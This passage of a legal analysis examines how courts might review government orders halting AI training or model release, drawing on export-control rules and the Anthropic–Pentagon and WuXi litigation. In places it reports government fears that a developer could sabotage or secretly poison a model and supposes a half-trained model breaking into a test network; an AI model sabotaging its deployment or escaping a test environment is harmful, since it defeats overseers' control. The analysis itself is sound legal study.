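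The most relevant recent example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which bound companies around the world to a threshold based on computing power before anyone could formally comment on the number. BIS now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capability that BIS adds up across a data center. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, and comments are open until January 19, 2027.

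BIS has a legal basis for making the chip rule effective immediately, even without an emergency. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts rules issued under the Act from the APA's requirements for notice, comment and delayed effect. BIS cited that section in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule it published ten days before the chip rule. The chip rule amends the same export regulations, so the exemption would cover it too.

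BIS would have had difficulty showing good cause. It had treated cloud computing as outside export controls since 2009, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the new rule "long-awaited". The rule also gives data centers already serving the affected customers 90 days to get a license, longer than many comment periods.

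Comments on an interim rule can still change the details. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies write to BIS about the threshold and how it combines linked data centers. But BIS has no urgent reason to respond. BIS issued its affiliates rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November. When BIS extended the suspension in November 2026, it wrote that it had not considered the public comments and would do so in future rulemakings.

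An agency that wanted to limit domestic training could not rely on section 1762, which covers only action under the export statute. To skip public comment, it would have to show good cause or find another exemption.

### What a developer gains by winning

If the agency lacked good cause to skip public comment, the usual remedy is vacatur, meaning the court cancels the rule. Courts do this often, and Chief Justice Roberts once described D.C. Circuit judges as vacating agency actions "five times before breakfast". The agency can't easily argue that the missing comments would have made no difference, since nobody knows what they would have contained.

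The agency can then propose the same limit, take comments and adopt it again. After *Mack Trucks*, EPA took comments and issued a new penalty rule. The competitors had to sue again, and they won again in 2013 because EPA had not given proper notice of a related change. Persistent opponents can gain a lot from procedural challenges, but neither ruling permanently barred EPA from offering such penalties.

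A developer that sues over an interim rule also has to move quickly. If the agency takes comments afterward and issues a final rule, a court may dismiss the challenge to the interim rule as moot. The final rule is fairly safe from a challenge over public comment, since the Supreme Court held in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020) that comments taken after an interim rule can satisfy the APA for the final one.

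Sometimes a court finds a violation but leaves the rule in force. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit held that TSA should have taken comments before it made body scanners the main method of screening airline passengers. The court let TSA keep using the scanners because removing them would have disrupted security, and TSA did not issue its final rule until 2016. A judge who believed a training limit was preventing a catastrophe could do the same, and the developer would still have to obey the limit and leave chips unused despite winning the ruling.

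Even so, a delay may be all the developer needs. If the agency takes four months to redo the rule and the training run has three months left, the run will finish before the new rule is ready. The agency's obvious response would be to send that developer a letter about that run, which it could do the next morning without asking for public comment.

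## Whether a court can review the order, and which court

A halt letter to one developer needs no public comment, and if Commerce issues it under the export statute, it is also exempt from most ordinary judicial review. A letter about the same model issued under another statute could get a full review. The agency's choice of statute can therefore prevent a developer from raising its best arguments in court, and it can also determine which court hears the case.

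### What a court can check under the APA

The APA generally lets courts review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A signed letter that forbids a training run on receipt should easily qualify. A phone call is harder to classify. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic its first deadline by phone in June.

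Judges care more about practical effect than form. On February 27, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced in a social media post that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. The government later conceded that he had no power to give such an order and argued that he therefore could not have meant it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still treated the post as final agency action, reasoning that an agency could otherwise avoid review by exceeding its authority or skipping the required procedure. But Anthropic lost one of its Administrative Procedure Act claims against five other agencies, including Commerce, because the evidence showed only that they had taken steps toward dropping its products.

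The court then asks, among other things, whether a final action is arbitrary and capricious. Under a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety, an agency fails this test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to reflect expert judgment. Judges mostly look at the administrative record, which is the reasons and evidence the agency had when it acted. They do not ask whether they would have stopped the run themselves. If an agency acts within hours, its record will probably contain little. Under this test, Anthropic could have challenged the June order by arguing that Commerce had ignored an important question, whether rival models could find the same software flaws.

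The APA also supplies two remedies, a section 705 stay while the case runs and vacatur at the end.

### The exclusions in the export and defense production statutes

A developer halted under the Export Control Reform Act would have neither remedy. Section 1762 of the Act, which lets Commerce skip public comment on export rules, is codified in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure* (50 U.S.C. 4821). It provides that functions exercised under the Act "shall not be subject to" sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, where the APA appears.

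The APA's sections in the 500s cover agency procedure. Sections 701 to 706 cover judicial review, including the right to sue, the arbitrary-and-capricious test, the section 705 stay and the court's power to set an order aside. Without the judicial review sections, a developer can still go to court, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether Commerce weighed the evidence sensibly. In that case, Anthropic's tests of rival models would have been much less useful.

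The exclusion does not cover some penalty proceedings, in which the company gets a hearing. A developer could in theory disobey the order and contest the fine, but few would do so under a threat of criminal prosecution like the one in Lutnick's letter. The previous export law had nearly the same exclusion, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section, but that law also said Congress wanted public comment on new controls where practicable. The exclusion is easier to justify for shipments to foreign buyers, which often involve diplomacy, than for an order that takes a product away from the American public.

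The Defense Production Act has a much narrower exclusion. Its *Public participation in rulemaking* section, 50 U.S.C. 4559, provides that a regulation under the Act "shall not be subject to sections 551 through 559". The exclusion does not mention orders or cover sections 701 to 706, so APA review remains available. Until 1992, the section excluded all "functions exercised under this chapter" from almost the entire APA. A developer would point out that Congress deleted that phrase from the defense statute and then used nearly the same words in the 2018 export control statute.

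The Defense Production Act replaces the APA's comment rules with its own. The public gets at least 30 days to comment on a regulation. In "urgent and compelling circumstances", an official can issue a temporary regulation first and take comments before making it final. These rules do not apply to an order addressed to one developer.

IEEPA, the sanctions statute, has no APA exclusion. Courts regularly review sanctions under the APA, though they defer heavily to the government on national security. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington used the APA to block Commerce's ban on TikTok downloads, finding that the department had probably exceeded its power under IEEPA. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter considered whether the administration could have used sanctions law instead of export rules. Sanctions law would have exposed the order to ordinary review. The export law therefore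 gives the government the most protection from a lawsuit, even though its text on domestic training is weak.

### When the president signs the order himself

The president can avoid APA review of his own decision under any of these statutes. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that he is not an "agency" under the APA, because Congress had not clearly said that he was. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court added that a president who exceeds his power under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. If a statute leaves a decision to his discretion, courts will not review how he used that discretion.

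Who issues the order matters most under the Defense Production Act. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* section lets "the President" issue orders he determines "to be appropriate", and presidents have delegated much of this power to their departments. If the Commerce Secretary used it to halt a training run, the developer could seek review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). If the president signed the same order, the developer could not seek APA review of his decision.

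But an official has to enforce a presidential order, and a developer can sue that official. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued Sawyer and won in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The California court relied on *Youngstown* in August 2026. President Trump had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He was not a party to the case, so the court granted relief against the agencies that had carried out his directive. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had no power to issue the directive. The court cited *Dalton* and found that a few passing references to procurement laws were not enough to prove the claim.

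### Claims that survive an exclusion

A developer that can't use the APA can still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee could not get APA review of his dismissal, but the Supreme Court let him argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. The Court reads a statute as barring constitutional claims only if Congress has made that intent very clear, and the export exclusion mentions only the APA. A developer halted under the export law could therefore argue that officials denied it due process.

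The company could also argue that officials halted its model to punish it for its public views, which would violate the First Amendment. Anthropic made this argument about the Pentagon's actions and succeeded in California but not in the D.C. Circuit. The argument requires evidence of motive, such as hostile posts by officials, and an agency that acts on test results may leave no such evidence.

A broader free speech argument is that offering a model is expression, so a halt is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which courts very rarely allow. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it recognized that code does things as well as expressing ideas. By analogy, a developer might get some protection for a model's weights or answers, but the courts have not settled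 the question. The argument is weaker during training, when the model has no audience and the government can say it is stopping a computation.

Without the APA, it is harder for the developer to claim that the agency exceeded its statute. The developer would need an ultra vires claim, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that these claims are very narrow. The commission had granted a 40-year license to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas and a local business argued that no law allowed such private storage, but only parties to the licensing proceeding could seek review, and neither was one. According to ELR's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Fifth Circuit had held that they could challenge ultra vires action anyway.

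The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an ultra vires claim is available only if an agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute, and Congress has provided no other meaningful way to get review. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* reports that the Court called such a claim a "Hail Mary pass", quoting an opinion Kavanaugh wrote as an appeals judge in 2009. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that the ruling could also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

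A developer halted under the export statute would struggle to find a specific prohibition that the order violates. Its main argument would be that Congress never gave Commerce power over remote access or domestic training, which is different from Congress prohibiting Commerce from regulating them. The major questions doctrine also depends on missing authorization, so it may be of little help in an ultra vires claim. If the court could apply the APA, it would decide the best reading of the statute for itself, but under the ultra vires standard Commerce could win even with the weaker reading.

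The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) is a close precedent. Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow blacklisting on human rights grounds. Because the Act excludes APA review, the company had to bring an ultra vires claim. It failed to get a preliminary injunction because it could not show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit. IEEPA does specifically prohibit restrictions on informational materials, but a company halted by an agency under IEEPA could sue under the APA and would not need an ultra vires claim.

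The developer's best reply is probably that the exclusion covers only "functions exercised under this subchapter". If the export law does not authorize a halt to training, Commerce was not exercising a function under it. An essay in Lawfare made a similar argument about a Pentagon procurement statute that bars review of actions "under such authority". But the court would then have to decide whether the order was lawful before it knew whether it could review the order, which would leave the exclusion with little effect. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit read the exclusion in the older export law as barring ordinary APA review but not constitutional claims or claims that the Secretary had exceeded his delegated power. A judge would still have to decide how obvious the excess must be, and *NRC v. Texas* suggests that it must be very obvious.

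### District court or court of appeals

Unless a statute provides otherwise, a developer sues in a federal district court, and it can usually choose between its home district and Washington, D.C. But Congress sends challenges to some agency actions, including many aviation and nuclear orders, straight to a court of appeals.

Anthropic had to challenge the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk under two statutes with different rules on review. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concerns the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Under 41 U.S.C. 1327, a company challenging that label must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice, and no other court can review it. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed its petition on March 9. The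 other statute has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that label in the district court in San Francisco.

The two courts disagreed. Anthropic won most of its claims in California on August 27 but lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit on September 25 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). It has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

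Neither procurement statute would let the government stop a training run, but a developer challenging a halt order would face the same differences between the courts. A district judge can issue a TRO alone, hear witnesses, and sometimes look beyond the agency's record. The California court admitted an email that a Pentagon official sent Anthropic one day after the Pentagon finalized the label, saying they were "very close" to a deal, and treated it as evidence that the stated security reason was a pretext. In a direct petition, appeals judges normally work from the agency's record. They can stay the order while they review it, but a developer that loses there can only ask for a rehearing or turn to the Supreme Court.

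A company that sues in the wrong court can have its case dismissed even if it is right about the law. The toy company Learning Resources challenged the IEEPA tariffs in the district court in Washington. The Supreme Court agreed with it about the tariffs but ordered the lower court to dismiss its suit, because such cases belonged in the Court of International Trade. Other importers had sued there and kept their victory.

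### Who benefits from an injunction

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which arose from challenges to President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that district judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. This limit should matter little to a developer challenging a letter about its own model. Complete relief for Anthropic in June would have meant letting it offer Fable 5 to everyone again, so its customers would have benefited without suing.

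A customer that sues alone is in a weaker position. If Legion LegalTech had won an injunction in June, the judge might have had to limit it to Legion's own access, including access for its Canadian developers. Commerce could then have kept the restriction on Anthropic's other foreign users.

Rival labs would have a similar problem if an agency set a computing limit for the whole industry. One lab's injunction would let that lab resume training, but its competitors might have to sue separately or seek a class action. A court could avoid this by vacating the limit for every lab under the APA. Lower courts have long vacated agency rules for everyone, and the Court in *CASA* expressly left open whether they can.

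The government may answer that a court should send a rule back for correction without vacating it. The California court weighed the seriousness of the Pentagon's errors against the disruption that vacatur would cause and found vacatur appropriate. It also approved an injunction, because vacatur alone would not stop agencies from carrying out the president's directive again.

If an order rests on the export statute, a lab could not use the APA to seek vacatur or a section 705 stay. If Commerce used that statute to limit many labs, each lab might well need its own injunction and could seek it only on constitutional or ultra vires grounds.

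### When the developer agrees to wait

A developer that pauses at the government's request may have no order to challenge. According to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. Mayer Brown quotes a developer's announcement from the same day, evidently OpenAI's, describing a "short-term step" that was "the strongest path to broader availability".

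Government lawyers would argue that a request is not final agency action, because the company remains legally free to refuse. They would also cite the company's announcement and the June executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. Keeping the arrangement voluntary protects the government from a claim it would probably lose, because the executive order invokes no statute that could support a mandatory system, as Just Security points out.

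Courts sometimes treat a request as an order if it comes with a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission called this advice, but the Supreme Court treated it as censorship. OpenAI could similarly have pointed to the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier as an implied threat. But *Bantam Books* was a free speech case, and an unspoken threat is hard to prove. Customers would have even more difficulty. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users lost their case against federal officials because they could not show that the officials had caused platforms to remove posts.

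A developer can test whether a pause is voluntary by asking the government's lawyers in court whether it may release its model. If they say yes, the developer will probably not get an injunction, but it can release the model. In June 2026 a judge in Washington refused to block a proposed $1.8 billion government fund because he "must take the government at its word" that the fund was dead, according to Law360's *DC Judge Will Take Gov't 'At Its Word' Trump's Fund Is Dead*. If the lawyers refuse to answer, the developer has better evidence that the request was an order. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no authority for the ban on contractors, but they would not agree to an injunction against his post. The California court noted their refusal when it held that the post was final.

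The federal review framework that followed the executive order is harder to challenge because the government has not published it. The Center for American Progress dates the framework's completion to early August. In October, Conner listed open questions, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1, it sued four federal bodies and asked for a preliminary injunction (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

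On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages), including the seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). When asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government identified only a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. It argued that disclosing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited the confidentiality of business information and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

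The other 28 records are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared for access to a model before its release. The earliest is dated June 25, one day before OpenAI's announcement. The messages may be more useful in a lawsuit than the framework, because a developer could argue that officials who clear its customers one by one are granting permission, which the APA counts as a license. The labs already have the messages they received, but customers and rivals left off the lists would have to claim coercion without seeing the main evidence.

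Even if Protect Democracy wins, the court can order the government to release documents but not to end a pause. The Freedom of Information Act (section 552 of title 5) gives outsiders another argument, because it bars an agency from holding people to a general rule that the agency should have published but did not, unless they had actual notice of its terms. The export law's exclusion does not cover section 552, so this argument would be available even against Commerce. The argument would not help a lab that received a copy of the framework before agreeing to take part.

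## How courts weigh the developer's losses against public danger

Even in the right court, a developer has to persuade a judge that the halt does more harm than lifting it would. No court has made that comparison for a halt order. The nearest cases are two that Anthropic brought in March 2026, after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Both concerned procurement measures that limited who in and around the government could buy or use Claude, the company's AI model. None of the measures ordered Anthropic to stop training or offering a model, so the cases apply to a halt only by analogy. One court blocked the measures within weeks, while the other refused to suspend the label and later upheld it.

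### The dispute over Claude

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop them. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

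The next day President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced his ban on military contractors doing business with the company. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters applying the label, each under a different statute. It went to court five days later. The San Francisco case covered the president's directive, Hegseth's ban and the label under one statute, and the D.C. Circuit case covered the label under the other.

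### The injunction in San Francisco

Anthropic asked for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction on March 9. At a conference the next day, Judge Rita Lin decided to consider only the injunction, to give the government time to respond and herself a fuller record. The government filed its opposition by March 17, and Anthropic replied by March 20. The government's last evidence was due on the morning of March 24, and Lin heard argument that afternoon. She granted the injunction on March 26 but delayed it for seven days, which Anthropic did not oppose, so that the government could ask the appeals court for an emergency stay. The government appealed on April 2 but never asked for the stay.

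Lin found that officials had probably punished Anthropic for its speech. A plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the official response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Hegseth had accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance", and the Pentagon had complained in an internal memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that the government had acted because the company refused to change its contract. But the same two restrictions had applied since the Pentagon began using its special version of Claude in March 2025, and the government had praised the company throughout. Lin reasoned that if the contract were the only problem,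 the Pentagon would presumably have just stopped using Claude.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond. Anthropic first saw the memo after it sued. The government can act without notice in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned of a freeze. But the Pentagon had used Claude on the disputed terms for over a year and planned to spend six months removing it. The main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyer admitted he knew of no such ability. Lin thought Anthropic could have cleared this up if asked.

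The Pentagon had also skipped steps required by 10 U.S.C. 3252. The statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not open arguments over contract terms. The secretary must first determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and explain this to Congress, but Hegseth's letters contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

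To show harm, Anthropic cited three collapsed deals worth over $180 million, messages from more than a hundred business customers expressing doubts, and its chief financial officer's projection that it would lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin treated the financial losses, the reputational damage and the likely constitutional violations as irreparable. The government mainly argued that a hostile supplier might sabotage a military system. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, and she set the bond at $100.

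On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Lin could decide those claims without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. By then the government had largely dropped its argument about interference during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude, and that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that other agencies had meanwhile been working with Anthropic on Mythos. The government again asked for a seven-day delay, and this time she refused. She wrote that the government had obeyed the injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from doing so.

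The government's appeal of the March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit at the time of the August ruling. Both sides had asked the judges to wait for the D.C. Circuit. A final judgment normally supersedes a preliminary injunction, so the government would probably have to appeal the August ruling to keep contesting the case.

### The stay denied in Washington

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other label while it reviewed the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found little helpful precedent. They thought the balance of equities favored the government in any event, so they did not say who was likely to win.

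The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they saw it as mostly financial, even where Anthropic described it in constitutional terms. The company had not shown that it was speaking any less during the lawsuit, so they treated the alleged retaliation as financial harm too. They were also unsure how much money Anthropic would lose. Amodei had said publicly that the label would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and there was some evidence that the dispute had been good publicity. He had told employees in an internal memo that Anthropic was second in the app store.

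The judges counted the country's ongoing military conflict in the government's favor. They wrote that a stay would force the armed forces to prolong their dealings with an unwanted supplier of critical AI services. They called this "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations" and weighed it against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The court did agree to hear the case quickly because Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and was likely to suffer some harm. It ordered briefs filed between April 22 and May 13 and scheduled argument for May 19. It also told both sides to address whether Anthropic can affect how its models work before or after delivery, the same question that had damaged the government's case in California.

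The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on September 25, more than four months after argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's majority opinion as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk covered by the statute. Rao joined the opinion, and Henderson dissented. Even though the case was expedited, Anthropic spent more than six months under the label before the court ruled.

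### Why the results differed

Part of the explanation is that the courts reviewed different measures, and a narrower order does less damage and is easier to defend. Lin reviewed a presidential ban across the whole government and a boycott that, read literally, would have stopped a defense contractor from running its customer service chatbot on Claude. The government conceded that no statute authorized the boycott. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a label limited to Pentagon work, and it pointed out that contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

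The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is more favorable to the government. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to show that an American company was an adversary. It also allows shortened procedures when there is an urgent national security interest.

Lin applied *Winter* and the D.C. Circuit applied *Nken*, but both courts had to consider harm and the public interest. The difference in tests mattered less than the order in which the courts took up the issues. Lin decided the legal claims first. She found likely constitutional violations, then counted them both as irreparable harm and as a reason why an injunction served the public. The D.C. Circuit went straight to the equities, so Anthropic had little besides financial losses to weigh in its favor. A developer that expects to win on the law would therefore want a judge who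 considers the legal claims first.

The two courts also disagreed about what interim relief would do. Lin thought the Pentagon could drop Claude under its ordinary purchasing powers, so suspending the label would not force anyone to use Claude. The D.C. Circuit assumed that a stay would keep Claude in military use, directly or through contractors. The D.C. Circuit's view has some support, because the government argued in California that its ordinary powers would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that this concern was absent from the memo and that existing rules seemed to cover it.

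Lin and the D.C. Circuit had different evidence, which explains the circuit's April ruling better than its September one. Lin had sworn statements from Anthropic's engineers and executives, and could question the government's lawyer in person. In April, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the stay from written filings, with the technical question still open. But by September it had full briefs, and according to Bot Mutiny it drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from an under secretary's memo, as Lin had. Lin thought the government had no articulable basis to suspect sabotage, while two appeals judges thought it had ample support. Some of that disagreement must come from how far each judge was willing to defer to the government.

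### When lost money is irreparable

Judges usually don't treat lost money as irreparable harm, because the losing party can pay damages at the end of the case. But sovereign immunity protects the federal government from claims for money unless Congress has consented, and the consent in the APA doesn't cover damages. Both courts therefore counted Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable harm, and a developer could count the rent on idle chips for the same reason.

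The loss must also be substantial. Otherwise, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a company could meet the test by losing a single dollar. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that tests and manufactures drugs for other firms, gets about 70% of its revenue from American customers. In June 2026 the Pentagon put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which barred it from Pentagon contracts. The government argued that WuXi's losses so far were trivial compared with its annual revenue of $6.7 billion.

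Chief Judge James Boasberg rejected that comparison. The case law does not require a loss to reach some percentage of revenue, he wrote, and WuXi had documented millions of dollars in affected business within weeks, with more customers still leaving. Those customers were unlikely to return, because a drug company that changes manufacturers may have to validate the process again and make new filings with the Food and Drug Administration, and few would repeat that work to switch back.

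An AI developer would have a hard time proving that a halt would permanently lose it customers. Many business customers can switch models fairly easily, so they may leave within days of a halt but can return just as easily. Stronger evidence would be long contracts that customers had canceled, or products they had rebuilt around a rival model. If the order stops a training run, the new model has no customers yet, and the easiest loss to prove is the cost of idle chips and staff, because the developer has the invoices. Losing its lead over competitors may cost the developer far more, but that loss depends on what other labs do, and a judge could find it speculative.

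A developer's size may also work against it. A startup that will run out of money during the halt can show that it would not survive long enough to benefit from winning. A large lab can show bigger losses, but the D.C. Circuit treated potentially significant losses as "relatively contained" when it weighed them against a military conflict.

### The WuXi injunction and the limits of deference

WuXi sued the Pentagon on June 11, requested an injunction on June 29 and won it on August 7 because the Pentagon had misread its own sources. Anthropic's stay request against the Pentagon had already failed in the same city.

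The Pentagon gave three reasons for the listing. The first was that a Chinese state-owned company held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, but the web posts the Pentagon cited reported that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. The other two reasons were research partnerships with universities and a hospital tied to the Chinese military or its defense industry. The table cited as evidence listed WuXi only as a third-party laboratory in studies that other companies had applied to run. One applicant was the University of Michigan, and Boasberg remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make the university a Chinese military company too.

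Boasberg accepted that review of national security decisions is "extremely deferential". He deferred to the Pentagon's views on how dangerous China's strategy is and how much a company's ties to the state matter, but not to a misstatement of what a document said. By analogy, a judge would probably accept officials' opinion that a certain score on a hacking test makes a model too dangerous to release, but would be much less likely to accept it if the officials had misread the score or taken it from a different model.

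In weighing the equities, Boasberg reasoned that the public interest in a strict list was inseparable from the public interest in an accurate one. The injunction also placed little burden on the government. It applied only to WuXi, forced nobody to buy from the company, and left the Pentagon free to list it again for better reasons. He set the bond at $1 and refused to suspend the injunction during an appeal because the government had devoted only one sentence to the request.

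Judges Lin and Boasberg both set nominal bonds because the government could not show that the injunction would cost it anything. An agency that had halted a dangerous model could at least try to estimate the damage from an injunction in dollars, so these small bonds are weak evidence of what a judge would require in a halt case.

### What each side would have to prove about a safety halt

In both cases where the company won an injunction, the government could still protect itself by declining to buy from the company. A halt order protects the public only while it is in force. If a judge suspends it, the training run continues or anyone can use the public model. An order issued for safety is therefore harder to block than anything Judges Lin or Boasberg considered, provided that the danger is real.

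A developer's best response is probably to offer the judge a compromise. It could propose to continue training but not release the model, to let government testers examine partly trained versions, or to lock down the weights under outside supervision. A judge worried about harm to both sides could then write conditions into the order. The developer would also need sworn evidence of its losses and a strong argument that the order was unlawful, preferably one that goes beyond the lack of a hearing. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before putting it on the same list as WuXi. But as Lin noted, the court left the listing in force while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. An AI developer could likewise win on procedural grounds and remain under the halt order.

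The developer formally has the burden of proof. But once it has shown that the order is probably illegal, the government needs more than a general statement about national security. Lin wanted evidence that the measures would avert a "specific articulable risk", and the government had none. To justify a halt, the government would have to explain what the model can do or will probably be able to do, how this could cause harm outside the lab, and why the harm might happen before the court could finish the case. Timing matters most for a training run, because if the danger arises only when the company releases the finished model, an order against release would protect the public just as well.

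The government's own behavior would also be evidence. Lin doubted its claim to fear sabotage by Anthropic because Hegseth had just threatened to declare Claude essential to national security and Michael was still trying to close a deal. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. An agency that halted one lab while its rivals ran equally capable models would face the same difficulty. It could answer that it had to start somewhere, but it would have to explain why it chose that lab.

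### Predictions of catastrophe and secret evidence

Nobody made a credible forecast of mass casualties in Anthropic's two cases, so they do not show how a judge would treat one. Older cases suggest that courts take such forecasts seriously even when the proof is incomplete. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful kinds of training. It accepted the government's prediction that this help would free up resources for violence, without demanding detailed proof. But the Court also wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and Lin quoted that line against the government.

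In an extreme case from 1979, the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb, but he granted the injunction. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. The government dropped the case that September, after others had published similar information.

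Applied to AI, Warren's reasoning would let a small chance of catastrophe outweigh almost any loss a developer could prove. Officials can imagine a catastrophe from any sufficiently advanced model, so this reasoning would justify every halt, and a judge would therefore want evidence that the chance is real. Warren had sworn statements from senior officials and a statute that specifically restricted information about nuclear weapons. An AI agency today would have no comparable statute, but it might well have test results. Those would be more persuasive than the Pentagon's memo, which identified no technical means by which Anthropic could do what the Pentagon feared.

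Lin called the risk that Anthropic would poison its model "undisputedly hypothetical" because nothing in the company's conduct pointed toward sabotage. A developer would say the same about the risk from a model that has not finished training, but that objection would be weaker if the half-trained model had already broken into a test network. The forecast would then have some basis, and the parties would argue about how much worse the finished model would be. Government lawyers told Lin that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise. She replied that even "maximum deference" could not make up for the lack of any articulable basis. The government's argument for deference would be much stronger with test results in the record.

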